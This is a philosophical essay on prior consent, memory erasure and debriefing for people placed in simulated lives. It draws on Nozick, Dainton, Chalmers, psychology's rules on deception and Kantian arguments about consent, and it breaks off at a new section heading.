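# Prior consent, memory erasure and debriefing for people placed in simulated lives

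## Agreeing to a simulated life and then forgetting the agreement

A simulated life is a stretch of conscious experience in an artificially generated world that the person inside believes is real. Nobody can yet produce one, but philosophers have written about such lives for decades, mostly to ask what anyone can know about the world or what makes a life go well. In some of their best-known examples, the person chose to enter the simulation. They learned what the machine does, accepted the offer, and then lost the memory of accepting it, because someone who remembered would be unlikely to believe the simulated world was real. They therefore agreed in advance to hold a false belief and to have someone else maintain it.

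Psychologists face a much smaller version of this situation. Some of their experiments work only if the subjects misunderstand what is going on, and the profession has norms about when researchers may mislead people and what they must tell them later. Debriefing means telling a deceived person afterwards what was false and why, and dealing with the effects. A reviewer who applied norms of this kind to a proposal for a simulated life would have to decide whether the agreement permits the deception, and whether the people who ran the simulation owe disclosure when it ends.

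An *entrant*, the person outside the simulation, first gives *prior consent*, which means agreeing before anyone alters their memory. The *operator*, whoever runs the simulation, then removes or blocks some of the entrant's memories, including at least the memory of having agreed. The *simulated self* is the mind that then lives inside the simulation. It has a separate name because philosophers dispute whether it is the same person as the entrant, and calling both "the participant" would assume that it is. The simulated life lasts for hours or decades and then ends.

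When the simulated life ends, the operator may or may not restore the entrant's old memories, and the entrant may or may not keep the memories of life inside. Someone with both sets remembers both lives. Someone with only the old memories wakes to a gap, as after an anaesthetic, and someone with only the memories from inside enters a world they have never heard of. Losing both is also conceivable, and would be grim. An operator who promises only that "memory will return" has not told the reviewer which outcome to expect.

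### Nozick's machine

The most famous example in the literature contains most of this sequence. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while actually floating in a tank. The customer chooses the experiences beforehand from a large library that businesses have compiled by researching other people's lives. Each selection covers two years, after which the customer gets "ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank" to select the next two. Nozick writes that in the tank "you won't know that you're there". He also allows for a few moments of distress between deciding and plugging in, when the customer has committed to the machine and still knows about it.

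Nozick's 1974 question is whether to plug in "for life", in programmes of two years each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, mistakenly gives two years as the length of the whole stay. The difference matters considerably for consent, because a customer who spends forty years in the tank makes the choice twenty times. The time for choosing is still very short. Each break lasts either ten hours or ten minutes, which over forty years adds up to roughly eight days or little more than three hours. Nozick included the breaks so that people could pick new experiences, not as a safeguard.

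In 1974 Nozick did not explicitly say that the person in the tank forgets entering it. He wrote that they will think it is all actually happening, which would be hard for someone who remembered climbing in. He made the forgetting explicit when he returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989): "Upon entering, you will not remember having done this". His reason was that knowing a machine had produced the pleasures would spoil them. The 1974 machine has scheduled breaks in which the customer chooses again. The later one has none and can be programmed for tomorrow, for a week, for a year or for good, although the question Nozick pressed was again about the rest of one's life. He left open what the customer remembers during a break in the earlier version. They must at least know what the tank is, or they could not choose anything, but they may or may not also remember the last two years.

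The operator will often have to remove more than the memory of entering the simulation. *Universe creation on a computer* (McCabe, 2018) describes a man whom a scientist kidnaps in his sleep and connects to a computer. If his memories are left intact, the simulated world can fool him only by matching the real one in detail, including its layout, apparent history, laws of nature and his own body. If the scientist suppresses his memories and supplies others, the simulated world can be as different as the scientist likes. McCabe also describes a willing player of a far-future game whose technology replaces the player's memories with the character's. The player "would have no memory of deciding to enter the game world".

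The philosopher Belshaw, whose objection the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, makes much the same point against Nozick's experience machine. People who know they are nothing special will find it odd to be suddenly rivalling Proust, so a machine that offers exceptional lives must alter far more than one memory. The more the simulated life differs from the entrant's own, the more memories it must erase. A reviewer should therefore probably be wary of any proposal that claims to erase only the memory of the agreement, since the entrant may well also lose memories of their children.

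### What kind of simulation, and what kind of mind

The vocabulary for these differences comes mainly from Barry Dainton's *Innocence Lost* (2002). Dainton was mostly interested in whether we might all be living in a simulation already, but his classification is useful apart from that question.

The most important distinction for a case of consent and forgetting is between original and replacement psychology. An entrant with an original psychology keeps their own mind while their surroundings change, like McCabe's kidnapped man. A *replacement psychology* is an artificial set of memories, beliefs, desires, preferences and personality traits that replaces the entrant's own. Someone can also have a replacement psychology in real surroundings. Dainton imagines a person who receives a replica of Napoleon's psychology and then wakes up in their own bed, perceiving their own room in the usual way.

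In a full simulation with a replacement psychology, a person's surroundings and psychology are both artificial. Dainton calls the people in it "doubly deceived" because they are wrong about where they are and who they have been. A woman there who remembers her father teaching her to swim never had that father or that lesson.

The second error needs separate attention because some philosophers would deny the first. David Chalmers (2003) argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that someone who has always lived in a computer simulation is mostly right about their surroundings. Their thoughts about tables have always referred to things made of bits, which exist and behave as tables should. On learning the truth, they would discover what tables are made of and would have no reason to conclude that tables don't exist. Chalmers maintains this view in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a later reply to commentators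 on his book *Reality+*, where one of his main theses is that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. An operator might hope to take some comfort from this, because if the simulated house is a real house of an unusual kind, perhaps nobody has lied about it.

The comfort is limited, first because the argument covers only lifelong residents. Chalmers reaches a different verdict on someone who was connected to the machine only yesterday. If that person seems to be gambling in Las Vegas, their belief "I am in Las Vegas" is false, because their idea of Las Vegas took its meaning from the city outside. Their beliefs about the past are still true, but their beliefs about the present are not. He contrasts this person with someone who was recently created, complete with memories, in an equally new simulation, and who is mostly right about the present but badly wrong about the past.

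An entrant with a replacement psychology falls between these two cases. Like the new arrival in Las Vegas, they have a real history outside the simulation, but the memories they consult are as artificial as those of the newly created person. Their word "England" could refer to the country outside or the simulated one, but this makes no difference to the swimming lesson. No theory of what simulated objects are can turn an invented childhood into one that the person had. Even on the view most favorable to simulated worlds, they still have a false belief that the operator put there.

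Dainton also divides simulations by what produces the experience. In a *hard* simulation, somebody intervenes directly in a brain. In a *soft* one, a computer program generates the whole stream of consciousness without a brain. (*Natural evil*, a later paper by Dainton, relabels hard simulations as Type-2 and soft ones as Type-1, and adds a Type-3 for artificial physical worlds such as the domed television set in the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero does not know that his family are actors.) A person in a hard simulation has a body outside it and can be woken up, but a mind that begins in a program has no earlier life in which anyone could have asked for its consent. There is also some doubt, which hardly arises with a living brain, about whether it would be a mind at all. Dainton is unpersuaded by functionalism, the theory that anything with the right causal organization has a mind, whatever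 it is made of. If functionalism is false, computer-generated people may feel nothing, and there may be nobody to deceive.

A *communal* simulation contains several subjects, each with their own mind, who can compare notes about their world. An *individual* simulation contains only one subject, and the other people who appear in it are part of the simulated environment. The operator of an individual simulation misleads only the person who agreed to it, but a reviewer of a communal one also has to ask whether the other subjects agreed. Those subjects can be of different kinds. Dainton points out that the world of the film *The Matrix* mixes human beings, whose brains are wired in, with "agents" who exist only as software.

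Finally, a simulation can be *active*, with the subject's choices coming from their own psychology or its replacement, or *passive*, with the program fixing every experience, including apparent decisions. Dainton takes Nozick's machine to be passive and solitary, which fits the 1974 text, where the customer preprogrammes everything. In 1989 Nozick relaxed both features slightly by adding an optional random device and a variant in which everyone receives a coordinated part of one shared illusion. Someone entering a passive simulation could in principle read the script before consenting. An active simulation has no such script, so prior consent has to cover a life whose events nobody, including the operator, can know in advance.

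### Three cases

The first case, the *short visit*, comes from Dainton. Someone worn down by a 22nd-century job decides to unwind with a couple of days in the past. They wake in early 19th-century England, during the Napoleonic wars, believing they are a typical person of the period. Dainton uses this case to answer the charge that simulators wrong the people they deceive, and sees no harm in it. Dainton's visitor brings on the hallucination without help, but in the reviewer's version an operator runs it, so a second party might owe the visitor something. At the end the visitor remembers everything from both lives. That feature comes from a similar example in Dainton's later paper, in which a 22nd-century child spends a few hours of a history lesson as an ordinary person of the early 21st century. The child has no memory of their real self during the trip but remembers the trip vividly afterwards.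 The visitor here is an adult because children raise separate difficulties about consent.

In the *long study*, a volunteer lives in a simulation for thirty years for research, with a replacement psychology. At the end, the operator restores the volunteer's old memories, and the volunteer also keeps the memories of the simulated life. The simulation is active, since researchers would learn very little from watching a prewritten life for thirty years. Dainton thought few people would want to spend large parts of their lives this way, but a study needs only a few volunteers.

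This lasts some 5,500 times as long as the short visit, and the extra length not only enlarges the falsehood but also changes what the simulated self remembers. A volunteer who goes in at thirty comes out at sixty. By then the implanted memories of an invented childhood are a smaller share of the total, and the rest come from three decades of work, quarrels and attachments that the simulated self lived through. Dainton warns that people who emerge from a simulation might find that their personality was as artificial as their surroundings. He adds in a note that, on some theories of personal identity, nobody survives so sharp a psychological break, so whoever emerges would be someone else. Strictly, that worry also applies to the weekend in Napoleonic England, but few people would be troubled by it there.

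The third case is the *created inhabitant*, a mind that begins inside the simulation and has had no other life. This assumes the mind is conscious; otherwise there is nothing to review. Dainton's largest example is the ancestor-simulation, a rerun of all human history up to the present, whose maker would be deceiving billions of people for thousands of subjective years. Dainton notes that the contrast between original and replacement psychology does not apply to these people, because they have no outside life for a replacement to displace. A created inhabitant is therefore usually mistaken about less than the volunteer is. The childhood they remember did take place there, unless the operator started the simulation partway through and filled in the earlier years. But unlike the volunteer, they were never asked for consent. In a communal simulation, they may also be the volunteer's neighbour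 or spouse.

Answering one of the reviewer's two questions does not settle the other in these cases. The visitor agreed on Friday and on Monday remembers agreeing, so they learn most of what needs disclosing from the returning memory, without the operator's help. The volunteer will also remember their agreement, made thirty years earlier, but cannot learn from that memory what the researchers did in the meantime or which of the neighbours were conscious. The created inhabitant never agreed, so any excuse for the deception must rest on something other than consent. Disclosure is also harder to time, because the inhabitant may cease to exist when the simulation ends and so could not be told afterwards.

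## What psychology's rules on deception allow

Psychologists often deceive their subjects. *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* (Clarke, 1999) cites a survey of more than a thousand articles from four leading social psychology journals, published from 1959 to 1979. The survey found that 58 percent of the studies involved some deception. The most notorious example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Subjects believed they were giving another person electric shocks for wrong answers. Nobody received any shocks, and Milgram was actually recording how far subjects would go when an authority figure told them to continue.

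Psychology's rules on deceptive experiments are the nearest thing to a precedent for reviewing simulated lives. Researchers may not hide expected pain from the people they recruit, but they may deceive them about other things if they judge that the study is worth it and see no other way to do it.

### The tests in force

In the United States, the main professional rule is standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code. Part (a) allows psychologists to run a deceptive study only if they have determined that its "significant prospective scientific, educational, or applied value" justifies the deception and that no effective nondeceptive method is feasible. Part (b) forbids deceiving prospective participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Part (c) requires psychologists to explain the deception afterwards.

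Nobody has a good way to weigh a study's value against the deception it uses. Clarke could find no attempt to quantify the benefits of any particular study and compare them with the burdens on its subjects. He also finds it odd that the benefits go mostly to the researchers and to science, while the subjects bear nearly all the burdens.

Reviewers face the same difficulty when they ask whether a study could avoid deception by using another method. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (Wendler, 1996) discusses an experiment on aggression by Don Cherek. Subjects typed at a computer to collect points, and Cherek told them that another person, at a linked computer, might steal some. They could steal points back, protect their account for a while, or go on earning. The other person did not exist. A program occasionally subtracted points, and Cherek measured aggression by how often the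 subjects retaliated. He could have avoided the lie by seating a colleague at a second computer, but the colleague would have made some typing errors, and Cherek would have needed a larger sample to make up for them. Wendler argues that two reviewers could agree about these drawbacks and still disagree about whether to accept them, because the answer depends on how bad it is to deceive someone about an opponent who does not exist. In an individual simulation, where the other people are part of the environment, the simulated self has the same false belief about everyone they know.

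The 1992 version of the code allowed researchers to reject any alternative that was not "equally effective". Wendler wanted the word "equally" removed, since avoiding deception is worth some loss of data, and the current standard omits it. This makes it harder to justify the long study, in which a volunteer spends thirty years in a simulation with artificial memories. Its researchers would have to show that they could not learn enough from volunteers who know they are in a simulation, or from people outside. Longitudinal studies already follow ordinary people for decades with little deception.

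The short visit, a weekend in Napoleonic England, also fits the standard badly, but for a different reason: nobody is studying the visitor, so there is no scientific value to weigh. Wendler limits his argument to deception for the good of science or medicine, and sets aside deception for the subject's benefit as a separate problem. Most of what follows therefore applies more directly to the volunteer than to the visitor.

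*To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (2025) describes a study that came a little closer to a simulated world. Researchers told participants that they were testing whether an immersive studio would suit campus parties and similar gatherings. They had actually placed actors there to portray cues of sexual assault, so that they could see what bystanders would do. The researchers cite familiar conditions for such a deception: honest methods cannot answer the question, the findings matter, and participants get a prompt and careful debriefing, after which they may still withdraw. Neither these conditions nor standard 8.07 requires researchers to ask participants beforehand whether they mind being deceived.

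Part (b) is stricter than part (a), but it can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, it protects only *prospective* participants, people who have not yet enrolled. An operator who told the entrant frankly about thirty years of toothaches, quarrels and funerals would comply, because only the simulated self, who is already enrolled, would hold false beliefs. On the stricter reading, psychologists may not use deception at all in research that they expect to cause pain or severe distress. The long study would then break the rule, since hardly anyone gets through thirty years without severe distress. The operator could avoid this by removing grief from the simulated world, but the researchers would then be studying something rather unlike a human life.

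The stricter reading may become the explicit rule. The draft revision of APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), which the association released for comment, prohibits deception whenever physical pain or severe emotional distress "is reasonably foreseeable", and no longer refers to prospective participants. But the draft also drops the requirement that a study's value be significant enough to justify the deception, and keeps only the condition that researchers could not achieve that value without deception. Taken literally, this would allow researchers to deceive subjects for a trivial finding if they could not get it any other way. Like the current standard on deception, the draft does not require researchers to tell subjects in advance that someone will mislead them.

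Public comment on the draft closed in March 2025. *Ethics*, a page on which the International Association of Applied Psychology tracks such codes, reports thousands of comments. The task force was still presenting a "current draft" in August 2026, according to *Ethics Committee Presents*, a listing for the APA convention. Psychologists therefore still work under the code that took effect in 2017, including standard 8.07.

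The Common Rule, a federal regulation, adds separate tests for most research on human subjects that the US government funds. It normally requires a committee called an institutional review board to approve each study before it starts, but it exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults from most of its requirements. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. One of the regulation's examples is solving puzzles under various noise conditions. If such a study involves deception, the exemption applies only if the subjects agree to take part after being told that they will be unaware of or misled about its nature or purposes.

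No simulated life would qualify as a benign behavioral intervention. To erase a memory, the operator must alter the entrant's brain, which is hardly behavioral or benign.

A study outside the exemption goes to the board, which may approve a consent form with missing or false elements only if the research involves no more than *minimal risk*, among other conditions. Risk is minimal if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations and tests. Oddly, the conditions do not include telling subjects that they will be misled. A researcher with a harmless puzzle therefore needs subjects' permission to deceive them if the study is to be exempt, but may not need it if a board reviews the study.

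The sensible comparison for minimal risk is with an ordinary day or a routine check-up. An operator might try to exploit the definition by arguing that the volunteer will face only the risks of daily life, because the simulation consists of daily life. But over thirty years people lose their parents, get divorced and fall seriously ill, and a definition that let a researcher arrange all of that would exclude very little. A board would also have to count what the volunteer gives up outside, including thirty years with their actual family, and could not plausibly call that loss minimal.

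### Permission to deceive

The federal exemption resembles a 1996 proposal by Wendler, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health. He called it *second-order consent*, in which subjects agree to be deceived without learning what the deception is. He and his later co-authors call the practice *authorized deception*.

Wendler's case rests partly on a questionnaire used by Fleming. Alcoholics often give misleading answers to direct questions about drinking, so Fleming hid such questions among others about smoking, weight, exercise and drug use, and presented the questionnaire as a survey of general health. When he told the subjects afterwards, a third were upset. Two-thirds of those said they supported the study and would take part again, and Fleming concluded that this kind of deception was acceptable. Wendler focused on the remaining third of the upset subjects, one in nine of all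 subjects, who minded enough to refuse to take part again. Because the lie was small, he inferred that many of them objected to deception itself, whatever its content.

The inference is plausible but uncertain. Drinking is a touchy subject, and some of those who were upset may have resented the interest in their drinking more than the disguise. But Wendler thinks that surveys of this kind underestimate the harm, because people dislike seeing themselves as victims and tend to play down what happened to them. He also notes that, awkwardly, researchers must deceive some people to find out how much a deception upsets them.

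If deception itself upsets some subjects, it is a risk of taking part, and researchers are supposed to disclose risks. Wendler argued that the 1992 code was inconsistent because it prohibited concealing "unpleasant emotional experiences" yet required a debriefing that would predictably cause some. The current standard, 8.07, mentions only *severe* emotional distress, which few of Fleming's subjects can have felt, so its wording largely avoids the inconsistency. The argument still has some support in the code's separate standard on informed consent, under which psychologists tell participants about foreseeable factors that may influence their willingness to take part. One person in nine refusing to do it again looks like such a factor.

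Subjects given Wendler's consent form read that researchers have intentionally misdescribed several details of the study, that the investigator will gladly explain them accurately at the end, and that anyone who dislikes this use of deception may decline without penalty. He chose the word "details" deliberately, because researchers may not misdescribe anything that would affect a subject's decision to enroll. He interprets this broadly, to include physical risks and also the study's purpose if subjects might have moral or religious objections to it. For example, someone opposed to research on genetic differences between races should not discover afterwards that they contributed to it.

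A second version of the form covers studies that mislead by leaving things out. Wendler counts silence as deception when subjects' ordinary assumptions will predictably lead them to a false belief about the study. Patients assume that doctors prescribe real drugs, so a placebo trial would be deceptive if it didn't tell them, as trials normally do, that they may get either the drug or a placebo. By this definition, an operator could deceive the simulated self without saying anything false, because people generally assume that they are not in an experiment, and certainly not in one that began before they can remember.

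Wendler and Franklin Miller extended the proposal in *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004), ruling out deception about a study's potential benefits as well as its risks if it would affect willingness to take part. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005), Miller, Wendler and Swartzman offered a fuller consent form. Subjects learn that the investigators have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that valid results depend on this, and that an explanation will follow at the end. They also learn that an independent ethics committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits. Wendler had left out this last assurance in 1996 because he feared it would make people worry about risks that did not exist, but he conceded that subjects who know about one lie may suspect others and may need the assurance.

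Placebo researchers had often been much less candid. In one experiment they gave asthma patients inhaled saline and described it either as a drug that opens the airways or as one that narrows them. They reported that all the patients had given informed consent, which Miller and colleagues find puzzling, since nobody had told the patients about any deception. Another team, studying the stimulant dexamfetamine, warned on the consent form that some information "may be inaccurate". The team used the balanced placebo design, which has four groups. Two are told they will get the drug and two are told they will get a placebo, but one group in each pair gets the opposite, so the researchers lie to two of the four groups. Miller and colleagues consider "inaccurate" an understatement at best. It would be an even greater understatement on a consent form for a simulated life that lasts thirty years and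 includes an invented childhood.

Their proposal has had some influence in medicine. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* (2023), a review of trials in which some patients receive a fake device, lists requirements for justifying deliberate deception, one of which is that researchers fully disclose that they use it.

Disclosure at the end cannot replace this permission. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing with compensation for negligence or restitution for a crime, which the victim should get but which does not cancel the infringement of their rights. The subjects had a right to decide whether to take part on the basis of the relevant facts, and debriefing comes after they have taken part. Clarke rejects "after the fact consent" for the same reason, since subjects who are allowed to withhold their data have still been through an experiment they might have refused. Um (2024),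 in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, adds that an apology does not help either, because a researcher who planned it along with the deception cannot be very sorry. Longer studies make all this worse, because subjects who withdraw their data do not get back the time they spent, which might be an hour in a laboratory but is thirty years in the long study.

### Pools, proxies and domains

An obvious weakness of authorized deception as a form of consent is that the subject does not know what they are agreeing to. Wendler replies that no subject knows everything about a study. He considers consent valid if the missing facts would not have changed the person's decision, whether the study is honest or deceptive. In his view, a false belief about something irrelevant damages consent no more than having no belief about it.

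But someone other than the participant has to decide in advance what is irrelevant. Um gives the example of a participant who hates pink and would never have enrolled had she known that the laboratory walls were pink. A researcher who did not think to mention the walls has not been dishonest. But if the researcher deceives her about something on the assumption that no reasonable person would care, that excuse fails if she does care, because what mattered was whether *she* was willing. Um also argues that people have a right not to be deceived even about things that would not affect their choices. For example, people can have a right not to be deceived about their bank balance even if they don't plan to spend any of it.

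Several earlier proposals tried to give subjects more control. In a 1977 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, Milgram suggested that researchers ask people to join a pool of volunteers, after explaining that some experiments misinform their subjects and some cause emotional stress. Researchers would recruit only from people who had accepted this, and would not say which studies were deceptive. This is practical because a general warning gives subjects little reason to doubt the particular study they are in, though it also gives them little information about that study. A year later, in the same journal, the philosopher Alan Soble combined this kind of general consent with a proxy. The subject would name a friend or relative, who would hear the full details of the particular study and could refuse on the subject's behalf.

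Clarke's own proposal, *indirect consent*, leaves the final decision with the subject. He observes that people rationally buy packaged food without understanding its ingredients because they trust the agency that regulates it. They have made an autonomous decision based on testimony. Similarly, a subject could send a trusted relative, whom he calls Aunt Mabel, to learn everything about the experiment. She knows the subject well and has no stake in the research. If she reports that taking part would on balance be good for the subject, they can reasonably agree without knowing what the deception is.

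Clarke wants institutions to advise people who have no Aunt Mabel. A university ethics committee does not know any particular subject, but it could give conditional advice, for example that an experiment is suitable for most people but likely to harm those with a certain type of personality. The committee would then be giving subjects grounds for deciding, instead of deciding on their behalf as such committees now tend to do. His proposal works only if psychologists can say who will suffer and subjects can recognize themselves in the description. That may be possible for Milgram's experiment. The first volunteers for a simulated life would get little more than a guess, because there would be no earlier cases to learn from.

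Um considers authorized deception promising but finds the general warning too vague, and suggests two ways to make it more specific. In *disjunctive informing*, the researcher gives the possibilities without saying which is true, such as that a pill is either an active drug or sugar. The subject can then consider whether both would be acceptable, and the researcher doesn't have to lie. In *domain specification*, the researcher names the subject matter of the deception and promises honesty about everything else. Poker players similarly accept that others may mislead them about the cards they hold, but not about whether they have an extra card up a sleeve. In a placebo study, researchers might say that they may deceive participants about how effective the pills are and about nothing else.

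Such a statement has to be specific enough for consent and vague enough that the experiment still works. All these proposals are compromises, because a subject who knows what the lie is will not believe it. An operator who can erase memories can tell the entrant everything before they agree, including that the childhood will be invented, which of the neighbours will be conscious and what the researchers hope to learn. The operator can then erase that knowledge along with the memory of agreeing. The only exceptions are things nobody yet knows, such as how an active simulation will turn out. At least when signing, the entrant can therefore be better informed than the subject of any deceptive experiment in psychology. Psychologists use vague forms because their subjects remember what they have read, so a reviewer has no reason to accept a vague form from an operator whose subjects will not.

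### Whether a warning spoils the experiment

Psychologists cannot erase a subject's memory of being warned about deception, and the usual objection to such warnings is that they make subjects suspicious and bias the data. How much people still believe what they are told after a warning could also matter for simulated lives, because an imperfect erasure might leave the simulated self with a faint sense that somebody once mentioned a deception.

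David Holmes and David Bennett tested the objection in 1974, in an experiment that Miller and colleagues describe. They told one group of psychology students, but not another, that psychologists occasionally use deception to get unbiased responses. They then told both groups to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks at random times after a red light came on, but gave no shocks. The groups did not differ in pulse, breathing or reported anxiety, so the students who had heard about deception were apparently just as frightened as those who had not.

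The warning was mild, though, because the students heard only that *a few* experiments involve deception, not that theirs did. Richard Wiener and Patricia Erker came closer to authorized deception in 1986. They gave 68 psychology undergraduates transcripts from a real rape trial and asked them to judge who was responsible. They told some students the jury's actual verdict and others a false one. Half of the students had signed a consent form with the warning "you may be purposefully misinformed". The warning did not affect how they assigned responsibility.

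These results are weaker than they look, mainly because the subjects were psychology students, who know that psychologists deceive people. Those who received no warning may well have expected a trick anyway, in which case the experimenters were comparing two suspicious groups. A warning could have a large effect on people who start out trusting, and neither experiment would have detected it. Miller and colleagues make this point about patients, who expect the truth from their doctors and may react differently to learning of a deception. The second experiment was also small, with 34 students in each group. At that size, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

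Wendler uses the same fact about students to argue for warning them about deception. If many subjects already spend the session trying to spot the trick, the bias exists whether or not the researcher mentions deception. A researcher who does mention it can promise to explain later and ask subjects not to look for the trick in the meantime. This may be right, but it is a prediction, and Wendler called for experiments to test it.

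Miller and colleagues proposed a better test, in which researchers would randomly assign patients recovering from surgery to an ordinary consent form or one that authorized deception, then compare how much pain relief each group got from a placebo. In 2010 Andrea Martin and Joel Katz published a similar experiment in the journal *Pain*, but they induced the pain in the laboratory. Authorizing the deception did not change the size of the placebo effect. This result is more useful than the student studies in one respect, because placebo relief depends on what a person expects, and a warning that damaged belief should have reduced it. However, pain that an experimenter causes and can stop is very different from pain after an operation, and laboratory volunteers do not depend on researchers as patients depend on their doctors.

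Many economists avoid deceiving subjects altogether because they think it makes people suspicious of researchers and less suitable for later experiments. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) ran two preregistered studies with more than 2,000 online participants, who had an incentive to lie about coin flips and die rolls. Deceiving them about the purpose of the study did not change how honestly they behaved. The result counts against some of the economists' fears, but it does not show what happens when researchers announce a deception in advance.

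Warnings may also have drawbacks that averages do not show. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, a 2007 study based on interviews with potential participants, grants that authorized deception seems to respect autonomy. But it argues that participants would be very interested in guessing which part of the study was false, which could affect the results unpredictably, and that knowing they were being deceived might make them anxious, which would be bad for people with depression. Entrants would avoid most of these problems. They might be anxious between signing and the erasure, as Nozick's customers are before they plug in, but afterwards they would not know there was anything to guess.

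When deciding whether to enroll, entrants are in the same position as everyone else, because they still know about the deception. In a 2004 *BMJ* study of stroke patients, Han Boter and colleagues asked for consent to "postponed information", telling patients that they were holding back details of the study's purpose. According to Miller and colleagues, this had no substantial effect on enrollment. Holding back a purpose is milder than lying, so the finding may not apply to studies in which researchers lie to participants.

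Miller and colleagues would keep the warning even if it sharply reduced enrollment, because the drop would mean that eligible people did not want to be deceived, and that is not a good reason to deceive them without asking. Wendler cautions that people might dread the prospect of a deception far more than they would mind the deception itself, so a warning could scare them away from something fairly harmless. That could easily happen with an hour-long experiment and a vague form. But a candidate who declines after hearing a full account of thirty years in a simulation has probably understood it.

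## Whether a person can consent to being deceived about a whole world

An entrant who signs after reading a full account of the simulation has agreed to something, but some philosophers think nobody can agree to be deceived. If they are right, improving the consent form will not make signing it consent to deception.

The basic charge, which Dainton calls the Deception Objection, is that simulators act wrongly when they deliberately make people believe, and keep believing, that their simulated lives are real. The objection does not apply to every simulation, since an operator could tell people where they are. Dainton also thinks it is much stronger in some cases than in others. Someone who reruns all of human history deceives billions of people who never asked for it, and could only defend this by arguing that existing is worth being deceived. The operator of a short visit or a long study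 can't use that defence, because the entrants would exist anyway.

Dainton sees nothing wrong with a weekend visit to a simulated Napoleonic England. He considers the visitor deceived only "in a sense", because they freely chose to impose "a short-term and harmless delusion" on themselves.

### Brief, harmless and self-imposed

The short visit meets three conditions at once, and the reply might depend on any of them.

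Suppose a harmless, self-imposed delusion is no longer brief, and someone sets their own machine to give them thirty quiet years in a simulated village, with nobody else involved. The choice may be foolish, and unkind to the family outside, but it is hard to say who has wronged this person by deceiving them. Length matters mainly because more depends on a single decision. Someone who spent the thirty years in two-day visits would make about 5,500 decisions, all but the first knowing what a visit is like, while someone who goes in once for thirty years has to decide without that knowledge. Keeping a visit brief limits the harm from a bad guess, but it is not what makes the delusion permissible.

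Suppose the weekend is brief and self-imposed but includes a battle. People often frighten or hurt themselves for fun, but someone watching a horror film can remember that it is a film. The visitor at the simulated Waterloo believes that the man dying beside them is their brother. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) suggests using immersive simulations of disasters to make people take such risks more seriously, and warns that they could be traumatizing. The proposal doesn't require participants to forget that the disaster is artificial, and forgetting would presumably make the trauma worse. People may still choose to suffer, but only if they know roughly what the suffering will be.

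Even a pleasant delusion may be harmful. Dainton rejects the objection that a simulated life is worth less than a real one when the simulation is both active and communal, because people there lead their own lives in real company and lack only a material environment whose absence they cannot detect. But he compares the inhabitants of individual simulations to people with lasting, lifelike delusions. Such a delusion hardly matters if it lasts a weekend, but someone who spends thirty years devoted to a spouse who was only part of the simulation has arguably lost a great deal, however happy they were.

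In *How to Save Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Um adds that deceiving someone can disrespect their rights even if they never find out or never mind. Herrera has less patience with such worries. In *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'* (2001), he points out that decades of studies have found little evidence that deception bothers research subjects, and he thinks critics should show what the harm is. But those studies concern psychology experiments, so at most a reviewer could be reassured by them about the weekend.

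Finally, suppose that the delusion is brief and harmless but someone else imposes it. Dainton distinguishes imposing an uninvited delusion on others from choosing one for oneself. A reviewer has to judge an intermediate case, in which the entrant invites the delusion and an operator imposes it. If the operator only presses a button at the entrant's request, it makes little difference that the entrant didn't press it. But researchers who run a simulation for thirty years have their own aims and keep making decisions about someone who does not know they exist.

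This last condition matters most, because without an operator nobody else has deceived the entrant. Kant thought that people could wrong themselves, and he counted lying as a way of treating oneself merely as a means, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* says it is difficult to see how lying does this. But the best-known Kantian argument against deception is about what other people can agree to, and Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, doubts that it applies to what people do to themselves.

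### Why deception might rule out consent

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant gives the example of a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan, and says the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment.

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes "cannot" literally. Nothing the lender could do would count as agreeing to the false promise. The lender may still not mind losing the money, just as a thief may happen to steal something its owner was about to give them. Suppose the lender sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway. If the lender admits to knowing the promise is false, the money is a gift. If the lender keeps quiet, they are only pretending to accept the promise. In both cases the lender knows the truth, so they have not been deceived.

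Korsgaard concludes that people can assent to an action only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. If giving them that knowledge and power would turn the action into a different one, they cannot assent to it. In a 1985 article that Kahn quotes, Onora O'Neill similarly writes that when we deceive others, "their dissent, and so their genuine consent, is in principle ruled out". Korsgaard thinks lying is especially bad because the liar uses someone's reason as a tool, working out what to tell them to get the desired result.

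The argument is strongest against a simulated life. A dishonest borrower misleads the lender about one fact, but an operator supplies almost everything the simulated self has to reason from. When the simulated self decides to marry or move to London, they also produce data for a study they have never heard of, so they cannot decide whether to contribute. If the operator told them the truth and let them stop, the deception would be over, and if they stayed, they would be knowingly playing along in an artificial world.

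Korsgaard thinks one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a friend, because the Formula of Humanity describes an ideal that people can't always live up to when dealing with evil. This exception doesn't justify the operator's deception, since entrants have done nothing to deserve being lied to.

Kant's other main test, the Formula of Universal Law, is easier for the operator to pass. On Korsgaard's reading, an action fails this test if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. False promises to repay a loan fail because lenders would stop believing them. But operators could deceive every entrant, and even advertise the deception, and it would still work if they erased entrants' memories of the advertisements. The Kantian case against the operators therefore depends on whether the entrant can consent.

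### Agreeing first and forgetting later

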